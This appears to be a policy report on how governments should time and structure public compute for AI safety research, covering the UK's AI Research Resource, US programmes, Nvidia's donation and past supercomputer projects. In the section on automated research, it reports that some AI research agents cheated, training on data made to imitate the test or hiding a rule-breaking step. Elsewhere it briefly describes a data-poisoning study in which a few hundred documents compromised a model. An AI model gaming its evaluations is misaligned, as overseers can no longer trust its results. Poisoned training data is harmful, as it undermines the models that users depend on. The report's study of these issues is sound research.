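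The first pledge covered a fixed amount of compute for one research problem, while the second seems to cover a share of all the company's compute for any kind of safety work, which could include routine tests of products before release. A fixed amount soon becomes a small share of the total when a company grows fast. If its compute doubles every six months, 20 percent of what it had in July 2023 equals 5 percent of the total a year later and less than 0.1 percent after four years.

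OpenAI published no count of GPU-hours that would have let outsiders decide between the two conflicting accounts, so the dispute is weak evidence that companies break such promises. It is better evidence that a promise without a number of hours, a deadline and someone to check is of little use to a government planning its own spending. A public programme that reserves a share of its machine for "safety" without defining the word has the same problem.

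### What money for chips cannot buy

Some of the best-known independent groups can already pay for compute. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and a tenth of that would rent about 300 H100s for a year. Epoch AI received $600,000 for its compute budget in July 2026, enough to rent about 25 H100s for a year. The same funder gave it $22.7 million in general support in October. Compute is unlikely to be the main limit on what these two groups can do, though groups without such donors may be much worse off.

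Outside researchers often lack access to what they want to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. No public cluster gives researchers those systems or the records of how a company trained them. Chen and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, tried their methods on an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, they brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures they studied. An outside team with the same number of GPUs could not have run that test without access to the unreleased version.

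In autumn 2026 two companies began giving outside researchers access that more computing power cannot replace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

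METR had already done reviews using material withheld from the public, and extra computing power adds little to this kind of work. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers (METR, 2026). It read the unredacted text and assessed how much Anthropic had withheld and whether the stated reasons were good. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

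When METR relies on access granted by AI companies, readers have to trust it about evidence they cannot see, although METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on that evidence. By contrast, when researchers test an open-weight model on a public machine, anyone with similar hardware can repeat the test. The companies also choose who gets access, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR.

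Skilled people may be scarcer than compute. Wen and colleagues write that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Most of them work at Anthropic, which has enormous amounts of compute, so their experience may not match that of a university group with four GPUs. Some safety research hardly uses GPUs. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed experts on research with human subjects in AI safety and ethics, who ranked lack of time as the greatest resource barrier, followed by funding and finding participants.

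Model access, people and compute each become more valuable when the others are available. If a government's machine would sit idle because nobody can run the models that matter on it, a year spent negotiating access could be worth more than a year of GPU-hours. If companies grant access, the same machine becomes more valuable. Negotiation costs little and can start at once, so the government has little reason to delay cheaper forms of compute, such as vouchers, while it negotiates. It has more reason to delay a specialised, high-security machine that would have no use without the companies' consent.

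### When AI agents do the research

The shortage of researchers may not last. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers that tried to correct ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and complying with requests disguised to get past safeguards. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again.

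The agents proposed about 1,660 methods across the ten faults. The best method for each fault closed from 26 percent of the gap to a perfect score, for flattery, to 96 percent, for exploiting flaws in how a task measures success. Each of these methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also outperformed people. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the people submitted an idea once. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150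 for a human researcher.

This has two opposite effects for a government deciding when to commit compute. The first arises if agents get better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every model's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best of 24 human experts on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

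If efficiency kept doubling every three months, one GPU-hour a year from now would achieve as much as 16 today, so a government would get far more from the hours it held back. Gan's case for spending early fails if safety research becomes more than three times as productive during an 18-month takeoff. Efficiency would double six times in that period, making it 64 times higher. Even with the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, the same compute would produce about eight times as much research. In an 18-month window, a machine that opened 12 months late would still produce about three quarters of the results of one that opened on time, compared with one third if efficiency stayed constant.

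This trend may not continue, or extend to the hardest safety problems, because it covers less than a year and only eight tasks. Developers would also have little time to apply findings that arrive in the last six months. And the gain comes from better agents, which can use chips that are already installed, so a government that buys a machine now will still benefit from next year's agents. One that waits for those agents before ordering a machine with a two-year lead time would miss the whole window. The trend is a stronger argument for letting researchers save their allocated hours for later than for postponing the purchase.

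The other effect is that compute starts to replace researchers. A team of three people can supervise only so many experiments, and any GPUs those experiments don't need stand idle. With agents, the same team could keep dozens or hundreds of GPUs busy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how compute for experiments could then become the bottleneck, if better models are of little use without more experiments. In that case, CSET's 2022 survey, in which talent ranked first, would be a poor guide to what safety researchers need in 2027.

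Research on small models still needs little compute. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study used about 830 GPU-hours for all their training, which Isambard-AI could supply in under ten minutes. Repeating the work on models a hundred times larger would take far more. Public GPUs would also cover only the experiments. The agents ran on Claude, so an outside team would have to buy its automated researchers from a company whose models it may want to test, or use an open-weight model that would probably be weaker.

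AI agents do best where a test can show whether they have succeeded. Much of safety research has no such test, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and the paper estimates that another expert would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

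With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. The human ratings used as the standard are also not very reliable. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussing their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent by keeping only pairs on which the raters were confident and the scores were far apart. Models may be poor judges of safety research partly because researchers have not settled what good safety research is. *TasteVal* could measure results directly, which may explain why the same kind of model looks so much better there.

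Until models improve at this, people have to choose the problems, build the tests and check the results. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they detected cheating, such as training on data made to imitate the test or hiding a step that broke the rules. At that rate, a government that paid for a thousand times as many runs would have to catch tens of thousands of such cases, so it would need to spend some of its GPU budget on checking.

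## What current public compute programmes have delivered

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free time on national supercomputers. It started with two, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government published several commissioned reviews of the programme in November 2026.

### From funding to first users

The first stage cost £250 million. The government will have invested over £350 million in the two machines by 2030, according to *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for applications from UKRI, the agency that distributes most public research money in Britain.

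Isambard-AI was delivered in two stages. Alam (2025), the chief technology officer of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, reports that the first 168 of its eventual 5,448 chips (3 percent) arrived in March 2024, a few months after the government confirmed the money. Pilot users started only late that year, so installing chips was not the only thing that took time. The centre also had to find people to run the machine, and grew from no staff to about 35 in two years.

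A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the number of chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn at three dates. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn had about 400 Intel chips available to early users. By July 2025 Isambard-AI had all its 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn had 1,024 Intel chips. Both totals were unchanged in April 2026.

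The consultancy London Economics, which evaluated the programme for the government, called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable". It was remarkable for a public project, but Isambard-AI still took about 20 months from the funding decision to full opening. If Gan's 18-month takeoff had begun with that decision, researchers would have had only the first 168 chips before it ended.

The chips are the main part of such a commitment that a government could hope to resell, and they account for about 60 percent of the £225 million usually given as Isambard-AI's cost. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the centre's director, values them at around £25,000 each, or £136 million in total, in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Much of the rest went on things that are hard to sell, though a successor on the same site could use some of them.

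### How much people used them

Officials learned how much demand there was for Isambard-AI only by opening it. A year later, close to 4,000 people had used it. They were working on about 1,000 projects, according to the BriCS podcast *Node to Node*. McIntosh-Smith said the numbers had grown faster than anyone expected because demand was "pent-up".

Salmon summarises the London Economics evaluation, which covers the set-up and the first period of operation. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to innovations, new products or new services. The vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources spent getting access.

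These answers are weak evidence of what the machines achieved. Users who hope for more free hours have a reason to praise the service, and a survey of users leaves out people whose applications failed. It also cannot show how many of the innovations would have happened anyway on rented chips. A better test is now possible because UKRI allocates some of the computing time by lottery. Reviewers sort applications into three tiers, and chance helps decide which middle-tier applications succeed. An evaluator could compare what the lottery's winners and losers go on to produce.

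London Economics found that capacity met demand during the period it studied, while the university says that every call for access has been oversubscribed. The two statements may describe different periods, and applicants may ask for more than they need when hours are free. The share of GPU-hours in use would be more informative, because the cost of each hour depends on it, but the university's account of the first year does not include that figure.

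Demand has probably risen since the evaluation. London Economics saw signs that capacity was starting to limit use as the government gave computing time to new groups, especially through Sovereign AI, a state-backed venture fund. Each company in its portfolio can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. At 80 percent use, Isambard-AI supplies about 38 million GPU-hours a year, so 38 full awards would use a year's supply.

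### How much of the time goes to safety

The *UK Compute Roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) divides the programme's capacity into a general track, a track for national science missions, and dedicated tracks for two government bodies, the Sovereign AI Unit and AISI. AISI decides how to use its computing time, which it needs for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems.

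This guarantee means AISI does not have to compete with drug discovery or fusion research for computing time on each project. But DSIT did not say how many GPU-hours it covers, so outsiders cannot check whether AISI gets enough, just as they could not check OpenAI's promise of 20 percent. For comparison, the University of Bristol keeps about 5 percent of the machine for its own research, according to TechInformed's *Isambard supercomputer drives real world use case*. That is about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, slightly more than the entire CAIS cluster for safety researchers could supply.

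AISI has used its computing time for at least two projects. In one, run with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers deliberately corrupted a language model's training data and found that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise the model, far fewer than they expected. The other examined how depictions of AI in the training data, including stories, affect a model's later behaviour. Both projects required researchers to control the training data, which they cannot do with a finished commercial product. McIntosh-Smith says that nobody could train a large language model from scratch in the UK before Isambard-AI.

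Other safety researchers have to apply through open calls. All the calls in the table come from UKRI except the last, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Subjects the call names |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000, within three months | Eight industrial sectors, among them defence and digital technology |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 over six months | Five government missions, such as growth and health |
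| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million over six months | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology, AI-driven discovery |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or 12 months | The same fields |
| Sovereign AI call for researchers | Set by the project | Fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, defence and national security |

None of these lists includes AI safety, but a safety project could apply as fundamental AI research or as work on new algorithms. It may start at a disadvantage in the Open Access call, because assessors score how well a proposal fits the priority areas, and the assessors are other applicants, most of whom presumably work in the fields listed in the call.

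The size of the awards matters too. The smallest Open Access award is about 60 times the compute that Chen and colleagues' agents used to train models against ten alignment failures. The Gateway route suits such studies much better, as 10,000 GPU-hours would have covered all that training 12 times over. At the upper end, 1.4 million GPU-hours would cost about £3 million to rent at October 2026 prices. An award of that size could support training experiments across several model sizes, which few independent researchers can afford.

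UKRI asks Open Access applicants to show that they have used GPUs before and that their research cannot progress without more compute. This keeps out people who would waste computing time, but also researchers who chose small projects because they never had access to a large machine. The call provides compute but no money, although the academics CSET surveyed said they would spend extra funds on people first. A government could get more safety research from the computing hours it already owns by funding researchers' salaries alongside some of them.

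Under the Open Access terms, UKRI and DSIT can pause anyone's access to make room for urgent national needs, and the roadmap gives security threats as an example. In an emergency, the government can therefore already turn a general scientific machine over to safety testing, without waiting for a rental market that may have sold out. Other scientists would lose time on the machine, and the switch would achieve little unless AISI had staff ready and permission to run the relevant models.

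### Growing twentyfold by 2030

The roadmap commits more than £1 billion to expanding AIRR from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The money is part of a package of up to £2 billion, which also includes a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

The government has staged this commitment, with spending that rises gradually and is due to exceed £300 million in 2029. DSIT says its choice of systems will change with the market. Owned supercomputers will do the training and the most critical work, while rented cloud capacity will cover sudden peaks and run finished models. Private partners may design, build and perhaps operate some machines. DSIT will reserve some capacity for new kinds of chips and wants to avoid depending on one supplier. These measures are sensible ways to lower the risk of stranded capacity.

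The plan depends on hardware becoming much cheaper. The first stage cost about £12 million per AI exaFLOPS. At that price, the other 399 would cost about £4.8 billion. The budget is little more than a fifth of that, so the cost per exaFLOPS has to fall by almost 80 percent. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, this would take nearly four years, so spending late is reasonable on price. Part of the fall could also come from measuring at lower precision, because chips perform more calculations per second when they use less precise numbers, and the roadmap's definition of an exaFLOPS does not specify a precision.

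Even if AIRR reaches its target of twentyfold growth over five years, its capacity will shrink relative to the companies'. The target requires growth of about 1.82-fold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Five years at that rate would multiply quarterly sales by 98, and AIRR's capacity relative to those sales would fall to about a fifth of what it was. If safety research depends on its share of total compute, as Gan assumes, the expansion would only slow the decline.

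Progress in the first year was modest. In January 2026, the government announced a sixfold increase in supercomputing capacity (DSIT, *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*, 2026), but the minister's April figures show no new chips at Isambard-AI or Dawn. The call for cloud access appeared on 17 July, a year after the roadmap, according to govdiff's record of changes to a government web page (*AI Research Resource*, 2026). A later version of that page (*AI Research Resource*) lists a machine called Zenith in Dawn's place and names AMD, a rival of Nvidia, among the partners.

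The government took a year to arrange rented computing power, although renting was supposed to be the fast part of the plan. Rental prices rose for much of that year.

### What the estimates of return and demand are worth

The central estimate in a companion report to the evaluation is that British investment in AI compute returns £6 for every £1 of public money. If that figure applied to safety research, the government would have no reason to wait, because the return would exceed the highest threshold in the earlier table, 3.73 times the cost.

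The figure has several weaknesses as a guide to safety spending. It estimates economic returns across all kinds of users, but the main benefit of safety research has no market price. It is also an average, and a twentieth machine would probably serve less valuable projects than the first, whose users had been waiting for years. Isambard-AI had been fully open for little more than a year, so most of its lifetime return was still a forecast.

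An estimate for an older machine is another reason for caution. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) puts the return on that machine at £8.30 for every £1, with benefits of more than £4.2 billion over five years. ARCHER2 may well have been an excellent investment for climate science and engineering, but the higher ratio doesn't mean that safety researchers should use a machine so poorly suited to AI. A high return for science in general is a reason to expect that a machine will find other users if safety research needs less of it than planned.

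Demand is even harder to estimate. In a report, the consultancy Technopolis estimates current British demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in H100s, and predicts that it will grow roughly thirtyfold, to 1.1 trillion, by 2031.

These numbers are doubtful. Supplying 33 billion GPU-hours a year would take almost 3.8 million H100s running continuously, more than twice the computing power of the largest known AI data centre. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of current demand. If that meant 15 percent of GPU-hours, the programmes would supply at least 5 billion a year, about 100 times what Isambard-AI could deliver running continuously. The 15 percent may describe where users get their compute rather than how many hours they use.

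The forecast for 2031 corresponds to about 126 million H100s in constant use, and the chips alone would draw about 88 gigawatts. DSIT expects the UK to need at least 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. To fit the forecast into 6 gigawatts, chips would have to do about 15 times as much work per watt as an H100. British users could rent some of the capacity abroad, but the forecast is still too uncertain to use for deciding how large a public machine should be.

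*UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a study by Technopolis and London Economics, drew on a survey that was open to anyone online. techUK, a technology trade association, circulated the survey in its *Call for input*, telling members that the results would help shape the country's future AI infrastructure. Anyone who wanted more public compute had a reason to respond and to predict high needs. Technopolis warns that current users of national facilities were probably overrepresented.

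The study also counted references to AI in five years of academic papers to find out where demand is growing. References grew most in arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. But a historian can write about AI or use a chatbot without needing time on a supercomputer.

The government's *Compute evidence annex* predicts that public-sector demand for compute could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. It attributes the growth mostly to healthcare and complex modelling. Safety research is unlikely to account for much of this demand, since most published safety studies use so little compute. A government deciding how much to reserve for safety would learn more from a list of projects that researchers would start if they had the computing time, with an estimate of how much each would need.

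### American programmes

The United States got its first users started faster than Britain by using existing federal machines and donations from companies. The National Science Foundation opened the pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The first call was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and 35 projects won computing time that May, four months after the pilot opened. Britain took about five times as long to open Isambard-AI in full.

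The call also shows that a public programme can prioritise safety. But "Trustworthy AI" is a broad heading, and the first projects included work on privacy and medical diagnosis as well as the safety of language models. Later calls covered AI research in general. In 2025 the foundation sought an organisation to run an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting service. Such a centre could give safety research a fixed share of computing hours, which separate calls cannot guarantee.

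The Energy Department's Genesis Mission works on a much larger scale. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, telling the department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform for research with AI. A month earlier, the department had announced plans for a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has. The order's priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors but, as in the British calls, not AI safety.

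These laboratories matter to safety because they can handle classified work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the federal government. In November 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, formed a task force on national security testing with several agencies, including the Energy Department and its laboratories. Los Alamos has already hosted OpenAI's o3. However, the task force does not guarantee CAISI a set number of GPU-hours. If a test had to start within days of a company handing over a model, an agreed share of a laboratory machine would be much more useful than a general promise to cooperate.

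### What Nvidia's offer does to independence

In October 2026 Nvidia offered British safety researchers $250 million of computing over five years. They will receive capacity through cloud companies in the UK instead of grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the recipients as leading academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents. Imperial College London is one of them, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026).

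The offer of $50 million a year is large for AI safety research. At October 2026 rental prices, it would buy 14 to 18 million H100 hours a year, at least six times the capacity of the CAIS cluster and more than a third of what Isambard-AI supplies to all its users at 80 percent use. It would buy fewer hours on newer, more expensive chips. The offer is tiny compared with industry spending, since Anthropic spends more than $50 million on compute and infrastructure in a single day.

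Researchers could start sooner than they could on a new public machine, because the cloud companies already have data centres. The government also avoids the cost and the risk of stranded capacity. In Trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomes the offer as a way to help make future AI safe.

Nvidia's conflict of interest differs from that of OpenAI or Anthropic. It earns most of its money from selling chips, so a laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in someone else's model does not obviously threaten it. It has more to lose from research that supports limits on training compute, taxes on GPUs or monitoring devices in chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said when announcing the offer that AI capability and AI safety must advance together, so researchers who conclude that capability should slow down would be contradicting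 their supplier.

Nvidia also makes AI models, including those in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. A group that tests these models on computing time donated by Nvidia is still independent in the narrow sense that Nvidia neither employs nor directs its members, but they know Nvidia can end the donation. They might quietly avoid certain topics, which nobody could detect from the published papers. This is a greater danger than Nvidia suppressing a finding.

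A few terms would reduce this danger:

- A public body such as UKRI, and not the donor, chooses the projects.
- Nvidia commits to all five years in a contract that it cannot end because of what researchers publish.
- Researchers can publish without asking Nvidia, and the government pays for work on topics where the company has a direct stake.

The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly advises governments that spend their own money on compute to insulate their strategies from industry lobbying. This is difficult in Britain, because Nvidia is a partner in AIRR and supplied every GPU in Isambard-AI. Researchers who turned down Nvidia's donation and applied for public hours on Isambard-AI would still be using Nvidia's chips. But their hours would come from a public body that answers to Parliament, and Nvidia cannot take back chips it has already sold.

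The offer could also weaken the government's own commitment. If officials think $50 million a year meets the needs of safety research, they may give the public hours to other users, and researchers could be left with neither when the five years end. Even a small fixed public allocation for safety would still give them some computing time.

### Whether governments can keep up

A broader objection is that governments cannot match what the industry builds. DSIT reports that the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to compute infrastructure in 2025 alone. Britain's whole package to 2030 is less than 1 percent of that. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* concludes that the UK "cannot and should not" compete to train the most advanced models, because it lacks the money, land and energy. The paper estimates that the UK has only about 3 percent of the world's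 computing power.

McIntosh-Smith argues that public computing capacity became essential once companies began cutting off access to major commercial models abroad without warning. A public machine lets researchers keep using open-weight models or train their own, but it cannot restore access to a model that its owner has withdrawn.

McIntosh-Smith has also said that Isambard-AI could train a "latest-generation model" in a few weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the cost of leading models. Four weeks on the whole machine is 3.7 million GPU-hours, worth about $10 million at October 2026 rental prices. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Even if the final training run accounted for only a tenth of that, it would take considerably more than a month on Isambard-AI.

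For safety research, the objection applies mainly to questions that require training a leading model. Testing a finished model takes far less compute. AISI's experiment with corrupted training data, run on Isambard-AI, also produced an important result. The Bristol centre is preparing a service that will run AI models for a wide range of users, which would suit repeated tests of open-weight models.

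## What past state supercomputer projects show

Isambard-AI opened about 20 months after the government agreed to pay for it. A bigger British machine, meant mainly for scientific simulation, will have taken more than four years to open, because the government announced it, cancelled it and then announced it again.

### Edinburgh: what a pause taught and what it cost

The national supercomputer ARCHER2 opened at the University of Edinburgh in 2021. Officials already believed that some scientific questions needed a machine about 50 times as fast, according to *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Such a machine would reach one exaFLOPS in high-precision arithmetic, a much stricter measure than the AI exaFLOPS used for AIRR. *National Supercomputing* (Parsons, 2025) dates the first draft of a business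 case to August 2019. Parsons directs EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, and wanted the machine built.

Reviews for the UK government recommended an exascale computer in 2021 and again in 2023. In March 2023 the Chancellor announced £900 million for an exascale computer and AI computing, and in October the government chose Edinburgh as the site. Data Center Dynamics reported that the machine would cost about £800 million and start work in 2025. HPC-UK's *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023) set out a two-phase design, which would have let the government buy part of the machine first and decide on the rest later.

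In August 2024 a newly elected government cancelled the project, along with £500 million for AI research computing. By then the university had spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the previous government had never allocated any money and that his department was £1.3 billion short (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). The Conservatives said they had fully funded the project (Villegas, *Funding for Edinburgh’s supercomputer ‘never existed’, says technology secretary*, 2025). An unnamed government source quoted in The Herald said it was cancelled because the plan favoured traditional simulation over AI. The National Audit Office attributes the decision to "short-term affordability challenges".

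That September, UKRI described the project as "paused, not cancelled". Ten months after the cancellation, the government restored it with up to £750 million.

The government seems to have learned little during the pause that changed its decision. It returned to the same site with nearly the same budget and roughly the same target. The new machine's advertised uses are still mainly simulation, such as aircraft engineering, extreme weather and drug discovery. If officials paused because they wanted a machine for AI, the new one is not very different from the original, although its GPUs will be able to run both AI and simulation.

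Hardware improved in the meantime. The 2024 design needed 24,000 GPUs, while Parsons expected in May 2025 that 8,000 to 12,000 of the chips available by early 2027 would reach one exaFLOPS. This has not made the project much cheaper. The £750 million covers construction, five years of operation and a reserve for overruns. The National Audit Office expects the machine to reach one exaFLOPS only in the best case. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) says it will reach at least that speed, but the government had not yet chosen a supplier. The £800 million may have covered different things, so the budgets are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of the large saving that Epoch AI's price trend would suggest. That trend measures the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, in which chips have improved much faster, so a buyer of AI hardware might have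 gained more from the same wait.

According to EPCC's autumn newsletter (2026), one benefit of the delay is that researchers have had time to adapt much of their software to GPUs. They could have done some of this with the first machine already running, because the 2023 plan would have kept ARCHER2 open alongside it until 2026 for people whose programs were not ready.

The most visible loss is a gap in service. ARCHER2 was due to close on 20 November 2026, and its successor will not be switched on until December 2027, about 13 months later. London Economics' estimate of ARCHER2's benefits works out at about £840 million a year, so 13 months without it would lose about £900 million, more than the new machine's budget. The real loss should be far smaller, because UKRI is funding some smaller systems and giving displaced users priority, and much of the research will only be delayed. But losing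 even a tenth of that value would mean losing £90 million, almost three times what Edinburgh had spent on the building.

The ten-month pause explains only part of the gap. The government restored the money in June 2025 but did not begin choosing a supplier until the end of July 2026. This second delay of more than 13 months was as long as the gap itself. In late 2025 UKRI was still warning suppliers that the date depended on approval of the business case. UKRI could also have kept the old machine, ARCHER2, running. EPCC's director calls it inexplicable that UKRI decided to close ARCHER2 before a replacement was ready. Suppliers become unwilling to support old supercomputers, but an extra year of support would probably have cost much less than a year without a national machine.

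Cancelling cost little money, since the £31 million was about 4 percent of the planned budget and nobody had yet bought the chips. The site also kept much of its value. According to the National Audit Office, the new machine can start in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection, which can now take several years to obtain. EPCC says the university installed the power supply in December 2020, alongside a room for a regional data centre. A site with power but no chips therefore survived a change of government and shortened the second attempt by years, as real options theory would predict.

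However, the university had taken that risk for the government. After one cancellation, a partner may ask for a written guarantee before it spends its own money again, and that guarantee would make the next pause more expensive. Coveney and Highfield argue in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024) that countries such as Germany and Japan had planned their exascale machines for more than a decade while Britain started and stopped.

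A smaller project might have been easier to protect. John Womersley, who advises the university and once headed one of Britain's research councils, told Times Higher Education that ten times as many scientific problems need a tenth of an exascale machine's capability as need all of it. Most safety research needs far less than that.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project: committing to the wrong hardware

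Starting a machine early avoids delay but can lock a government into a design that becomes outdated. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982. The ministry set up a Tokyo institute, ICOT, staffed largely by engineers on loan from computer companies, and planned ten years of work in three stages. By 1992 the government had spent about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million.

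ICOT aimed to build computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. It planned to do this with logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. Ordinary computers in 1982 ran such programs slowly, so ICOT designed machines in which many processors drew inferences at the same time.

The Japanese plan was a reasonable bet given what people knew in 1982. Companies had begun to use expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases, and many foreign researchers took the plan very seriously. Governments elsewhere feared falling behind. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million including industry's share, and the US military began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. Some of the money spent on AI in the 1980s was therefore a response to what Japan had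 announced rather than what it had built.

ICOT largely built what it had designed, including a prototype with 512 processors and a programming language to run on it. But ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they could soon run logic programs well enough at a much lower price. Workstations had a market of millions of customers, while ICOT was designing for almost none. AI then moved from hand-written rules towards systems that learn from data, so the method ICOT's machines were built for was no longer central to the field. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone.

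The three stages gave MITI two natural points to change course. It trimmed the goals but kept the specialised hardware, even though the progress of ordinary workstations was clear by the late 1980s. Stages protect a government only if it is prepared to act on what it learned in the previous stage.

One failure does not show that MITI's decision was wrong at the time. The project trained many researchers, and a research programme that never fails is probably too cautious. MITI's weaker choice was to tie nearly all the work to one approach. Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre faces similar uncertainty, since nobody yet knows which kind of quantum computer will prove most useful. The National Audit Office reports that the centre has paid for seven prototypes from different companies, using five technical approaches. Its business case set out firm plans for the first five years and only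 rough ones for the next phase.

A cluster of commercial GPUs carries less of this risk than ICOT's machines did, because sales to a large market fund improvements in GPUs. A public programme that spends heavily on an experimental AI chip faces a risk closer to ICOT's.

### K and Fugaku: continuing, and then changing use

Japan nearly stopped another supercomputer project halfway through. Since 2006, RIKEN, a national research institute, had been developing a machine later called K. In May 2009, during the recession, two of its three industrial partners, NEC and Hitachi, withdrew. RIKEN and the third partner, Fujitsu, dropped the part of the design that depended on NEC and continued with Fujitsu's processors alone.

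That November a new government reviewed public spending in open hearings. Renho, a politician on the review panel, asked what would be wrong with having the world's second-fastest computer, and the panel recommended a near-freeze of the project. Leading scientists protested, and within weeks the government restored most of the money.

The reviewer was right to ask, because first place in a ranking is worth little in itself. But the useful comparison in late 2009 was between the benefits of a finished machine and the remaining cost. The government had already spent about half of the eventual ¥110 billion. If the finished machine was worth exactly its full cost, it was a poor investment in 2006, but finishing it in 2009 returned about twice the remaining cost. That return is enough to meet the threshold for an investor with a 4 percent cost of delay and 20 percent volatility. Project managers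 may be tempted to exploit this arithmetic by starting cheaply and asking for the rest later, so a government should apply it only to money that it cannot recover.

K became the world's fastest computer in June 2011, opened to researchers in September 2012 and ran until August 2019. RIKEN and Fujitsu then built its successor, Fugaku, for about ¥130 billion. Freezing K in 2009 could have broken up the team that built Fugaku, though nobody knows whether another team would have done as well.

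Workers were still installing Fugaku when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. In April, about a year before full service was due to start, RIKEN opened the finished part to COVID-19 research. One group simulated how droplets travel through trains, offices and concert halls, and how masks and partitions change their path. Another screened about 2,000 existing drugs for molecules that might bind to the virus's proteins. The droplet studies soon informed public advice on masks and ventilation. The drug search produced candidates that still needed laboratory and clinical tests, so its practical value took longer to appear and was harder to judge.

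No business case for Fugaku could have included the pandemic, because nobody had foreseen it. Fugaku was useful in 2020 because it had general-purpose processors and researchers who could adapt existing software to a new problem. The droplet group, for instance, had experience simulating airflow around vehicles. Staff with equivalent experience would matter just as much if Britain switched AIRR to safety testing in an emergency.

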